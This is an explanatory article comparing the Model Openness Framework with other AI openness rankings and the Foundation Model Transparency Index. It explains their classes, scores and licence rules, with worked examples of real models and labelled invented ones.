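# The Model Openness Framework compared with other openness rankings and transparency indices

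## How does the Model Openness Framework classify a model?

The Model Openness Framework (MOF) is a scheme for rating the release of a machine-learning model by two things: which parts of the work its developer has published, and under which licences. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Model Openness Framework*, a paper that first appeared in March 2024. The seven authors came from the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind many large open-source software projects, and from IBM, Oxford and Columbia, among other places. In December 2024 LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for artificial intelligence, condensed the paper's rules into *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification*. (The research firm Forrester offers its clients an "Open-Source AI Model Openness Framework" with 12 criteria, which is a different thing.)

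A model's openness can be rated because a developer can release some parts of the model and withhold others. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights (or parameters), until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model, but can learn little from them about how they were produced. The other parts include the text or images used in training, the code that cleaned that material, the code that ran the training, and the tests behind the published scores. Without the training data, for example, outsiders cannot check whether it contained the answers to a benchmark (a standard test). White and colleagues observe that most developers release only the model's design and its final weights, which is usually called an open-weight model.

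An open licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the material for any purpose. Many models have narrower licences, which may forbid listed uses, forbid training other models on the outputs, or require users to negotiate new terms once some condition is met. Many more have no licence. White and colleagues cite a count of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in which about 65% of models and 72% of datasets had none. Some developers call their models "open source" without providing what the term implies, a practice critics call open-washing.

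White and colleagues trace much of the confusion to the word "open", which can mean that a file is downloadable, that its licence is permissive, that extra parts come with it, or that those parts are thorough. They therefore separate *completeness*, the availability of the key artefacts from the whole process of making the model, from *openness*, the use of open licences for those artefacts. Each component is either open or not, as with open-source software, and a licence that forbids even one use does not count as open.

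Two of the co-authors have since set a higher standard for completeness. Osborne (2025), in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, and Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, want each component to be thorough, well documented and usable on its own. The classification mostly records whether a component is present and does not test for these qualities.

### The components and the classes

The MOF groups 17 components into three classes. Class III is the lowest, and each higher class adds components to the class below. The table gives the lowest class that includes each component. "OSI-approved" describes software licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, that are on the list kept by the Open Source Initiative (OSI). CDLA-Permissive-2.0 is a Linux Foundation licence for data, and CC-BY-4.0 is a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution.

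| Class | Component | What it is | Accepted licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture | Code that defines the network's layout | OSI-approved |
| III | Final weights | The trained numbers, in a format common software can load | CDLA-Permissive-2.0 preferred; other open data licences or OSI-approved |
| III | Technical report | Performance, usage and implications | Open content licence, ideally CC-BY-4.0 |
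| III | Evaluation results | Test scores, with test names and versions | As above |
| III | Model card | Short sheet on intended uses, risks and evaluation | As above |
| III | Data card | Summary of the data and its collection | As above |
| III | Sample outputs (optional) | Examples of what the model produces | None |
| II, Open Tooling | Training, validation and testing code | Includes any fine-tuning code | OSI-approved |
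| II | Inference code | Code that runs the finished model | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation code | Code for the tests | OSI-approved |
| II | Evaluation data | Test material; a citation is enough for standard benchmarks | Open data or content licence |
| II | Supporting libraries and tools | Tokenisers, data loaders and the like | OSI-approved |
| I, Open Science | Research paper | Full account of methods and results | Open content licence, ideally CC-BY-4.0 |
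| I | Datasets | All data for training, fine-tuning, validation and testing | Any, or none |
| I | Data preprocessing code | Code that cleaned and formatted the data | OSI-approved |
| I | Intermediate weights | Snapshots from during training, with logs | Open licence, ideally for data |
| I | Model metadata (optional) | Software versions, lineage and similar | Open data licence |

A Class III release lets users build products on the model or fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose), but it does not let them confirm the developer's claims. Class II adds code that lets outsiders rerun the tests and see how the model was trained, but not what data it was trained on. Class I adds the data, so outsiders can audit the model from end to end or build a similar one.

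White and colleagues recommend a data licence for model weights. Most developers use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which White and colleagues think is a mistake because those licences cover software and don't directly address the right to modify and redistribute a set of learned numbers. They call this an untested legal grey area. Their rules still accept an OSI-approved licence on weights; a stricter rule would have excluded many developers who meant to be open.

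Descriptions of the framework differ on some details. White and colleagues define 17 components but refer to 16 when describing the procedure, probably because their licence list has a single row for final and intermediate weights. Le Hors also counts 17, but merges the two sets of weights and adds the configuration file described below. Supporting libraries are optional in Le Hors's slides and in one passage of the paper, but not in the specification's table of classes.

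### Working out a class

The developer first lists everything that went into the model, with the version, location and licence of each item, and matches the items to the framework's components. One document can count as several components. The developer then checks that each component's licence is one the framework accepts. The model qualifies for the highest class for which every required component is present and has an accepted licence. The developer lists the qualifying components and their licences in a configuration file, MOF.JSON, and declares the model's class, as no central authority assigns one.

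The Model Openness Tool (MOT), a website run by LF AI & Data, automates most of this. Its front page, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Framework (MOF)*, describes 16 questions that lead to a result of 1, 2 or 3. The tool's documentation, LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, explains how it determines which licence applies to each component. It looks first for a licence on the component itself, then for one covering all components of that type (code, data or documents), then for one covering the whole release. If it finds none, the component does not count as open. An open licence of the wrong type, such as a software licence on a document, passes with a warning. A model that qualifies gets a badge for its web page, and anyone can dispute a rating.

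Heron, an invented language model from a university laboratory, is Class I. The laboratory releases all its code under Apache 2.0, including the tokeniser it wrote, and its final and intermediate weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0, along with the training logs. A research paper under CC-BY-4.0 contains the evaluation results and takes the place of the technical report. The model card, under the same licence, has a section on the data that serves as the data card. Because the laboratory tested Heron only on standard benchmarks, it names the tests and their versions instead of supplying the questions. For training data, it links to public collections of web text, some under various licences and some under none. The links are enough because the laboratory also releases the preprocessing code.

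Now the laboratory's lawyers replace the licence on the final weights with one that forbids military use. Every class needs openly licensed weights, so Heron drops from the top class to no class at all. Had they put that licence on the training code instead, Heron would be Class III, the only class that can do without the code. (One step in White and colleagues' procedure reads as if any unacceptable licence rules out classification altogether, but their next step, and the specification, test each class separately.)

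Withholding a component can also change the class. If the laboratory restores the original licences but withholds the intermediate weights, Heron is Class II. If it publishes everything except the data card, which summarises the model's data, Heron has no class, because even Class III requires that card.

That last result is harsh because a class depends on the weakest required component, not on the total amount released. White and colleagues prefer this to a calculated index because developers can see exactly what they must publish to reach the next level. The drawback is that "no class" covers very different cases. Heron without its data card would get the same result as a model nobody can download.

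### Ratings of real models

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-documented case. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held a Class III rating in January 2025, and the Why Try AI blog post *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?* gives the same class. DeepSeek had released the weights and described its training methods but had not released the training data. Class III allows this because it requires a data card rather than the data itself.

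Meta's Llama 2 release looks similar, since it included the weights and architecture but not the training data. But White and colleagues class the Llama 2 licence as not open because it restricts use, so under the MOF's rules the model cannot reach even Class III. By the same reasoning, they count GPT-J, released under Apache 2.0, as open and BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain uses, as only "source-available".

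Amber, a language model from the LLM360 project, is at the other end of the scale. In a request on its Hugging Face page, *Add MOT badge to README.md file*, the user lehors states that Amber qualifies as Class I, and a maintainer accepted the badge. The account name suggests that Le Hors, one of the framework's authors, brought the rating to the developer. Ratings can change because anyone may propose an edit to a model's record, so a rating is best read with its date.

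### Must the training data be open?

The MOF's rules on training data contradict each other. White and colleagues say data is the component developers most often withhold. For Class I, developers must release their datasets but don't have to use an open licence. The datasets may be in the public domain, under copyright or under any licence, and the list of accepted licences includes "unlicensed". Yet White and colleagues write in their limitations section that the MOF "requires data to be open using an open license".

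The permissive rule is almost certainly the intended one. It appears in three parts of the paper, and LF AI & Data kept it in the specification, whose list of departures from the paper includes none about data. The rule is also practical, because a developer who trained a model on other people's web pages does not own the text and cannot put an open licence on it.

The strict rule still appears in other material. Le Hors's slides of May 2026 include the requirement "Every component MUST have an open license", with no exception for datasets. The tool's documentation gives special cases for papers, reports and cards, but none for data. Heron is therefore Class I under the specification's permissive rule but Class II under the slides' rule. White and colleagues also tell developers to leave any component without an open licence out of MOF.JSON, so Heron's file would list the model as Class I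 but omit the datasets that Class I requires. Even under the permissive rule, a Class I rating means that outsiders can inspect the training data, not that they may reuse it.

### Objections to the procedure

White and colleagues concede that the scheme depends on developers' honesty. They reply that a false claim damages the developer's reputation, and that members of the public can report it to the organisation that hosts the project. This should work tolerably well for licences and missing files, which anyone can look up, but much less well for checking whether the released files are themselves complete. If a developer publishes a dataset but leaves out a tenth of what the model trained on, an outsider has little chance of noticing.

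In an OSI forum thread about draft 0.0.9 of the organisation's definition of open source AI, a critic called the components of Class III, the entry level, "barely useful for inference" because the framework doesn't require the code for running the model until Class II. The objection has some force for unusual designs but is weaker for ordinary ones, because Class III already includes the architecture as working code and requires weights in a format that popular software can load.

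The MOF does not assess safety, bias, security or privacy. White and colleagues argue that other methods handle these better and that openness helps by letting outsiders audit a model. This is a fair defence of Class I but a weaker one of Class III, which by their own account lacks the components needed to evaluate a model properly. The licence rule also bears on safety. Developers who forbid harmful uses in the licence on the weights cannot qualify for any class, whatever else they publish, so qualifying in effect means giving up one of the few controls they have after release. How much this matters depends on how far such clauses restrain people who intend harm, and White and colleagues offer no evidence either way.

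The objection that has changed practice is about paperwork. In slides from September 2025, Osborne concedes that the MOF is complicated for developers, who must choose a licence for each component, keep licence files in several places and use the MOT to produce the configuration file. Most users do not understand what the licences imply and could easily miss a change to one component's licence. LF AI & Data has eased some of this by recommending the configuration file in the specification rather than requiring it (although one sentence still has "MUST"), and by letting the MOT accept a single licence for a whole release.

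Osborne's main remedy is a new licence, OpenMDW, dated April 2025. One short text covers the model and any code, data and documentation that the developer supplies under it. It permits use without restriction under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. It covers more than copyright because copyright probably does not protect weights, in which case an ordinary software licence has little effect on them. For the same reason, anyone who exercises the rights accepts the terms by doing so. Those who pass the material on must keep the licence and the notices of origin, but the licence places no obligations on the model's outputs. Anyone who sues over patents in the material loses all rights to it, unless the other side sued first.

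OpenMDW does not address missing components, and a developer cannot use it to license text that belongs to someone else. It also did not fully fit the MOF at first. Osborne describes it as compatible with every component, but the specification requires an OSI-approved licence for code. In September 2025, Osborne still listed OpenMDW as only "targeting" conformity with the OSI's definition of open source. In a table of recommended licences, Osborne recommended OpenMDW only for the weights and kept the older licences for everything else.

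## Why do graded openness rankings reach different verdicts?

BLOOM is a language model from BigScience, a research collaboration that published the code, documented the training data in detail and released the weights for anyone to download. The weights came with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which forbids listed uses, so BLOOM has no class under the MOF. Two schemes from 2023 that grade openness by degree put BLOOM, or a version of it, at or near the top, mainly because they give the licence little or no weight. The first has no licence test, and in the second the licence now decides one point out of 14.

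### The release gradient

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the ways of releasing a generative AI system into six levels.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Get more access over a set period while the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
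| Hosted | Use the model through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Query the model from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run the weights themselves, without some other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Get every component | GPT-J, BLOOM |

For most of the scale, a system moves up as outsiders get more direct access to the model itself. The last step depends on all the other components, including those that help people analyse risks, such as details of the training data, and those that help them replicate the model, such as the training code. An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Developers can restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to people they approve, but a fully open system has no such restriction.

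Solaiman wrote for developers deciding how much to release, and does not treat a place near the closed end as a bad mark. More openness helps outside researchers and auditors, and keeps a few rich companies from holding all the power over the technology. It also reduces the developer's control. A company that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse and limit requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can disable the content filters. A model released at one of the middle levels also may not stay there. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

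"Fully open" demands less than it seems to. A basic level of access and documentation for each component is enough, and Solaiman sets no condition on licences. BLOOM and GPT-J therefore share the top level, and White and colleagues use this pair to mark their difference from Solaiman, since they count only GPT-J as open. (Solaiman is also one of BLOOM's several hundred listed authors.)

Permission to use a model is of little help to people who cannot run it. BLOOM has 176 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Solaiman noted the general problem in 2023, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which is whether a component is available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. It divides access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. These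 are, roughly, whether people can afford to run a component, whether they have the skills to use it, and whether it does anything useful for them. Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight and two closed-weight models on these points and found that similar considerations applied to all four.

A hosted chatbot can reach far more people than downloadable weights that need a rack of servers. This weakens the case for reading the 2023 gradient as a measure of how many people benefit. The MOF doesn't address this problem because White and colleagues excluded the components for serving a model to users from its scope.

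### The openness leaderboard

*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) started a public ranking of ChatGPT-like text generators that aim to be open. It compared 15 projects on 13 features. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) added the model card as a 14th feature.

Developers usually train such systems in two rounds: they first train a base model on a very large body of text, then use instruction tuning to make it follow requests. Five of the 14 dimensions concern availability: the source code, and the data and weights for each round. Six concern documentation: code documentation, architecture documentation, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a data sheet. The last three concern access and licensing: an installable software package, an API and the licence.

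Each of the 14 dimensions scores 1 if it is open, 0.5 if partially open and 0 if closed, and all are weighted equally. Anyone can submit a judgement with a link to public evidence, usually the developer's own documentation, and an expert reviews each submission before publication. The half-marks let reviewers record that a model card exists but is vague, whereas under the MOF the card would simply count as present.

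Liesenfeld and Dingemanse are much less sympathetic to closed systems than Solaiman. They regard companies' appeals to AI safety as mostly a thin pretext for avoiding scrutiny and legal trouble. But they accept that experts should examine some datasets in private first, for example when the data may contain images of child abuse.

Their 2024 survey covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers called them open. OLMo 7B Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, ranked first among the text generators, lacking only a peer-reviewed paper and a fully open API. BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, was close behind. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were in the lower ranks, and most models in the bottom half had at most a generic description of their training data.

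For image generators, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse replaced the two instruction-tuning dimensions with watermarking (hidden marks that identify an image as synthetic) and filtering of users' requests. A developer gets full marks for stating clearly that there is no watermark, so these two dimensions reward disclosure more than release. Stable Diffusion scored well above the other image generators. Image generators often had RAIL licences, whereas text generators more often had unrestricted ones such as Apache 2.0.

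The data scores call for some caution because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider their own assessment of training data relatively superficial. They report that even the most open models in the survey described their data instead of sharing it directly. Class I of the MOF is stricter, requiring the developer to supply the datasets or link to them.

### The European index in 2026

In February 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched the European Open Source AI Index to replace the leaderboard. It also covers models for code, images, audio and video. On 27 August 2026 the index listed about 120 models. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, was first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ, and OLMo, the leader a year earlier. Llama 2 was around 100th. Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was second from last, and Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company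 Proton, was last. Proton described Lumo as open, but when the index's team added it in 2025, they found nothing about it that was.

The exact number of features is unclear. The index's documentation gives 14, the launch post mentions 15, and the menu for filtering models has 12, with no entry for packages or APIs. The features still seem to count equally. Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) wrote in *MusGO*, a post about a related framework for music, that the team was still exploring different weightings for different fields.

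The index's rule on licences has changed twice. In 2023, a true open-source licence earned the full mark and a less permissive one earned half. In 2024, a RAIL licence also earned the full mark. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued then that unrestricted licences may suit systems with minimal risk, while RAIL may suit the rest because it aims to regulate harmful uses. They saw the restriction as a merit, unlike White and colleagues. The current rules, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *main-database*, recognise only OSI-approved licences and extend the requirement to data and training code. This change brought the index closer to the MOF on licensing, but BLOOMZ was still third.

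### BLOOMZ, Llama 2 and an invented model

The table shows why by comparing the scores of BLOOMZ and Llama 2 Chat, taken from the leaderboard's final version, with those of Gannet, an invented chat model. Gannet's maker publishes the minimum for Class III: the tuned weights and the architecture code under Apache 2.0, and a short report with test results, a model card and a data card under CC-BY-4.0.

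| Dimension | BLOOMZ | Llama 2 Chat | Gannet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Base model's training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model's weights | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Instruction-tuning data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Code documentation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Architecture documentation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Preprint | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model card | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
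| Data sheet | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Software package | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| API | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Licence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total out of 14** | **12** | **3** | **3.5** |
| **MOF class** | None | None | III |

Gannet gets nothing for a preprint because its report comes with the download and is not in a public archive. The MOF accepts either.

BLOOMZ's licence hardly affects its rank. With no credit for the licence, it would have 11.5 points and still be second, ahead of AmberChat, which had 10. With full credit, which the written 2024 rule appears to require, it would have 12.5 and tie with OLMo for first.

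Llama 2 has six half-marks and no full ones. Its licence, like RAIL, aims to prevent harmful use. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse point out that RAIL requires users to disclose that a text is machine-generated, while Meta's licence only forbids them to claim that a human wrote it. Because of this difference, RAIL gets a half-mark on the leaderboard and Meta's licence gets zero.

Real models show the same reversal as Gannet. Amber has a Class I badge, yet its chat version scored two points lower than BLOOMZ. DeepSeek-R1 had a Class III rating in January 2025, and in August 2026 it was about halfway down the European index, more than 60 places below BLOOMZ. Both results are valid. A company that wants to build a product without legal limits on its use is better off with Gannet, but a researcher who wants to know how a language model was made will learn far more from BLOOMZ.

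The scores do not determine who may use the term "open source", though Liesenfeld and Dingemanse sometimes write as if they did. Dingemanse (2024) calls BLOOMZ's open source claim "well-founded" shortly after noting that OSI-approved licences do not fully cover the model. BLOOMZ's score of 12 out of 14 shows that it is far more open than Llama 2, but BLOOMZ still has restrictions on its use.

### Classes or scores?

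White and colleagues warn against confusing their classes with "a gradient measure of openness". They say the classes measure how complete a release is, once its components have passed a yes-or-no test of their licences. The licence test is not graded, but the three ordered classes still form a coarse scale, and White and colleagues themselves write of a model's "location on the spectrum".

The larger difference is that points in one dimension can make up for gaps in another, while a class has fixed requirements. OpenChat 3.5, a model from Tsinghua University, shared fourth place in the leaderboard's final version with 9.5 points, although it scored zero for both kinds of training data. This result is awkward for Liesenfeld and Dingemanse because they consider full disclosure of data a key to meaningful openness. They suggest giving data more weight where it matters most, but with equal weights,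 withholding all of it loses a model only two points. Another option is to keep the parts separate, as Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models and has its own openness index, does by plotting models' availability against their transparency.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object strongly that each step in simplifying a ranking loses information. The 14 judgements become a total, the total becomes bands like those on energy labels, the bands become a plain "open" or "closed", and finally only a single feature such as the licence counts. They call relying on a single feature one of the most effective methods of open-washing. If only an approved licence counts, a company can put one on the weights, the part that reveals least, and keep everything else secret. The company may benefit legally as well as commercially, because the European Union's AI Act exempts models under free and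 open licences from some documentation duties. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite fair trade coffee as a warning, arguing that companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé diluted the label's standards after adopting it.

Much of this objection does not apply to the MOF, because openly licensed weights earn no class without the other components. But Gannet's maker needed only some architecture code and a few short documents besides the weights to get an "Open Model" badge, and it revealed almost nothing about how it trained the model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would call Gannet open-weight at best. Their objection therefore applies strongly to Class III, less to Class II, which requires the training code, and very little to Class I.

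The complaint about yes-or-no tests is more serious, because BLOOM and a fully closed model both get no class. Readers can recover most of the detail that the class hides if they open the model's page on the MOT instead of looking only for a badge. The page shows which components the developer has released with a valid licence, which have an invalid one and which are missing.

The Gannet example supports White and colleagues' view that classes guide developers better than a calculated index. To reach Class II, Gannet's maker has to publish the code for training, running and testing the model, along with any test data of its own. The quickest way to raise Gannet's graded score, however, is to put the report in a public archive and open an unrestricted API, which would add about 1.5 points without revealing anything new about how the model was made. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse publish every judgement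 behind the totals partly because they know that people game metrics. The scores are still more useful than the classes for comparing existing models, because they distinguish between models that the MOF leaves unclassified.

### Was the MOF the first to check both?

White and colleagues' claim that "prior approaches do not evaluate both the completeness and openness of models" is wrong as worded. The leaderboard appeared in July 2023, eight months before the MOF, and its 13 features covered both the licence and the availability of code, data, weights and documents. They even cite the 2023 paper in their discussion of open-washing.

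In their leaderboard, Liesenfeld and colleagues gave each system a single judgement for its licensing, whereas the MOF judges each component's licence. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote in 2024 that the MOF "shows many likenesses" to their own dimensions, and noted its proposal that developers include a description of openness in the release itself.

### Combining the two approaches

*MusGO* (2025), by Roser Batlle-Roca and colleagues, adapts the leaderboard to models that generate music. It keeps the leaderboard's three-level judgements and ranks 16 models. The team revised the criteria in response to a survey of researchers in music information retrieval, the study of how computers analyse music. According to Kalra and Dingemanse, the respondents thought open code, weights and documentation more essential than an API or a software package, so the team divided the features into "essential"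 and "desirable".

Like the MOF's classes, that division tells developers what to publish first, and the half-marks still record partial efforts. Applying the same method to language models would mean deciding whether a licence for any use is essential or only desirable, which is the source of the disagreement over BLOOM. BLOOM would fall short if such a licence were essential, but lose very little if it were only desirable. A survey could establish what a particular group of users thinks, though company lawyers and university researchers might well answer differently.

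MusGO only partly covers how easily people can use a model, a gap that *Beyond Release* also identified in release decisions. *MusGU+* (2026), a proposal for evaluating music models from the musician's side, points out that MusGO partly considers computing requirements and applications for users but does not focus on them. Two models can therefore look about equally open even when a musician could easily use one and would struggle to run the other.

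## How does rating openness differ from rating transparency?

The MOF and the openness leaderboard rate models mainly by what their developers release, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) rates companies by what they tell the public. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) started the index in October 2023 with researchers from MIT and Princeton. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that other products build on, such as GPT-4 or Llama 2. The team judges each company by one flagship model and gives it a point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. In 2023 the team chose the models, but since 2024 companies that submit reports to the index have chosen their own.

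*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, human labour, computing power and money. The 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, abilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model, what they use it for, and how the company polices that use.

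Wan and colleagues define transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the model's weights. Their definition of openness is looser than the MOF's, which requires an open licence.

### Points for information

A company can earn most of the points without releasing any part of its model. For the "compute provider" indicator, it only has to name whose computers it trained the model on. Nine of the 13 companies did so in 2025. For "model cost", it has to state what the model cost to build. Only two companies did. IBM put one of its Granite models at $10 million. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and offers its flagship only through an API, put its model at $7–8 million.

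The "data laborer practices" indicator covers how a company pays the people who produce its training data, where they are and what protections they have. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that discloses that it pays less than a living wage still gets the point, because the index does not rate responsibility.

A company can earn some points without disclosing the fact itself. In 2025, a company that did not know its energy use could earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that knew it. In 2023, a company could earn a point on some indicators by explaining why it refused to disclose. A score of 60 can therefore represent fewer than 60 disclosed facts.

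### Gathering the evidence

In 2023 the index team searched company websites and ran a fixed set of Google searches. In 2024 it asked companies to write their own reports on all 100 indicators (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). The reports could include facts the companies had never published. Fourteen of 19 companies agreed to write one. In 2025 only seven of 23 did, so the team wrote reports for six more, with help from an AI agent that searched the same kinds of sources.

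Two team members score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or disclose more. In 2025 companies had a week to give a first reply, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points at this stage, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

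A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies know things outsiders cannot find, and that those that decline to write a report may be more secretive anyway. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned points, which fits the first explanation. Those companies also averaged 4.6 points, against 3.5 for the rest, on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a change log, which fits the second.

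### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Who wrote the reports | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7), index team (6) | 40.69 | IBM, 95 | Midjourney and xAI, 14 |

No later edition had appeared by early December 2026. (Wan and colleagues' abstract gives the latest average as 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds it to 41.)

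The first two editions used the same indicators but gathered evidence differently, which accounts for much of the rise. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 with the same model, Jurassic-2. In both years, customers could use the model only through an API. The company published its first model card and many new facts, but no weights.

Comparing 2024 with 2025 is harder because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team added 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones. It also made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

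The set of companies also changed. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, a decline roughly a third as large as the 17-point drop in the overall average. The four first-time companies averaged 21.5, and five from 2024 were no longer included, among them that year's top scorer, a joint entry.

Some of the decline is still due to companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not for its newer model. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Both companies faced the same new indicators, so stricter criteria alone cannot explain the difference.

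### Where the index and the MOF overlap

The MOF rates a single release, and a developer can have any number of releases rated. The FMTI rates a company, and it excludes universities and non-profits because their practices differ from those of businesses. This rules out the developers of OLMo and YuLan-Mini, two of the most open models on the European index, and would also rule out Heron's university laboratory.

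Several of the 2025 indicators correspond to MOF components, but many of them only require a developer to describe what the MOF requires it to release.

| MOF component | Closest FMTI indicator | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Open weights | Releasing the weights |
| Training and inference code | Code access | Releasing code to train and run the model |
| Datasets | External data access | Giving a third party direct access |
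| Evaluation code and data | External reproducibility of capabilities evaluation | Releasing the code and prompts |
| Evaluation results | Capabilities evaluation | Publishing results when the model comes out |
| Model architecture | Deeper model properties | Describing the architecture in detail |
| Data preprocessing code | Data processing techniques | Explaining how each method works |
| Data card | Data size, language composition and domain composition | Stating these facts |
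| Model metadata | Model dependencies | Naming the models it derives from |

Only the first four rows involve access to the material itself. Two more indicators require the code and prompts used to test risks and safety measures, so about six of the 100 indicators involve access. Releasing the weights directly earns one point.

Licences matter even less, because none of the indicators' definitions mentions an open licence. The closest indicator, "terms of use", requires only that a company publish its terms, and every company did so in 2025. A restriction like the one that keeps BLOOM out of every MOF class therefore does not lower a company's transparency score.

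The MOF has no components for labour, computing power, energy, cost, customers, misuse reports or protection for whistleblowers, so a developer can keep all of these secret and still qualify for Class I. But Class I requires the release of intermediate weights, and the FMTI has no indicator for them.

### Llama 2 and BLOOMZ in 2023

Llama 2 came first in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) with 54 points. BLOOMZ scored 53, although it scored four times as high as Llama 2 on the openness leaderboard. The two models had similar totals on the index but very different scores by topic.

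| Topic | Indicators | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Labour | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Compute | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Model access | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Capabilities | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Risks | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Measures against risks | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Usage policy | 5 | 2 | 1 |

BLOOMZ scored higher on data and labour, but Meta made up the difference mostly by reporting on risks and what it had done about them. The leaderboard has no separate dimension for risks or mitigations. Outsiders could download BLOOMZ and measure its risks themselves, but the FMTI gives credit only for what the developer discloses.

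BLOOMZ scored only one point for compute, which looks odd because Liesenfeld and Dingemanse cite a peer-reviewed study of BLOOM's carbon footprint as one of very few of its kind. Perhaps the score is low because the study covered the base model, while the index scored the instruction-tuned version.

### Open and closed developers in 2025

| Company | Flagship model | Weights | Who wrote the report | Score |
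|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Index team | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Index team | 32 |
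| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Index team | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Index team | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Index team | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Index team | 14 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Palmyra X5 show the difference most clearly. DeepSeek-R1 had a Class III rating under the MOF, but DeepSeek scored only 32 on the transparency index, with no points for usage data, impact or monitoring after release. Writer scored 72, with full marks for compute and usage data, but nobody can download Palmyra X5, so it cannot have a MOF class. A business choosing a supplier may well find Writer's disclosures more useful, but only DeepSeek's customers can keep running the model if the supplier withdraws it.

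Wan and colleagues conclude that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 for transparency and the eight closed ones about 35. The open developers scored higher in all three groups of indicators, with their largest lead in the upstream group. But among the open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged about 30.

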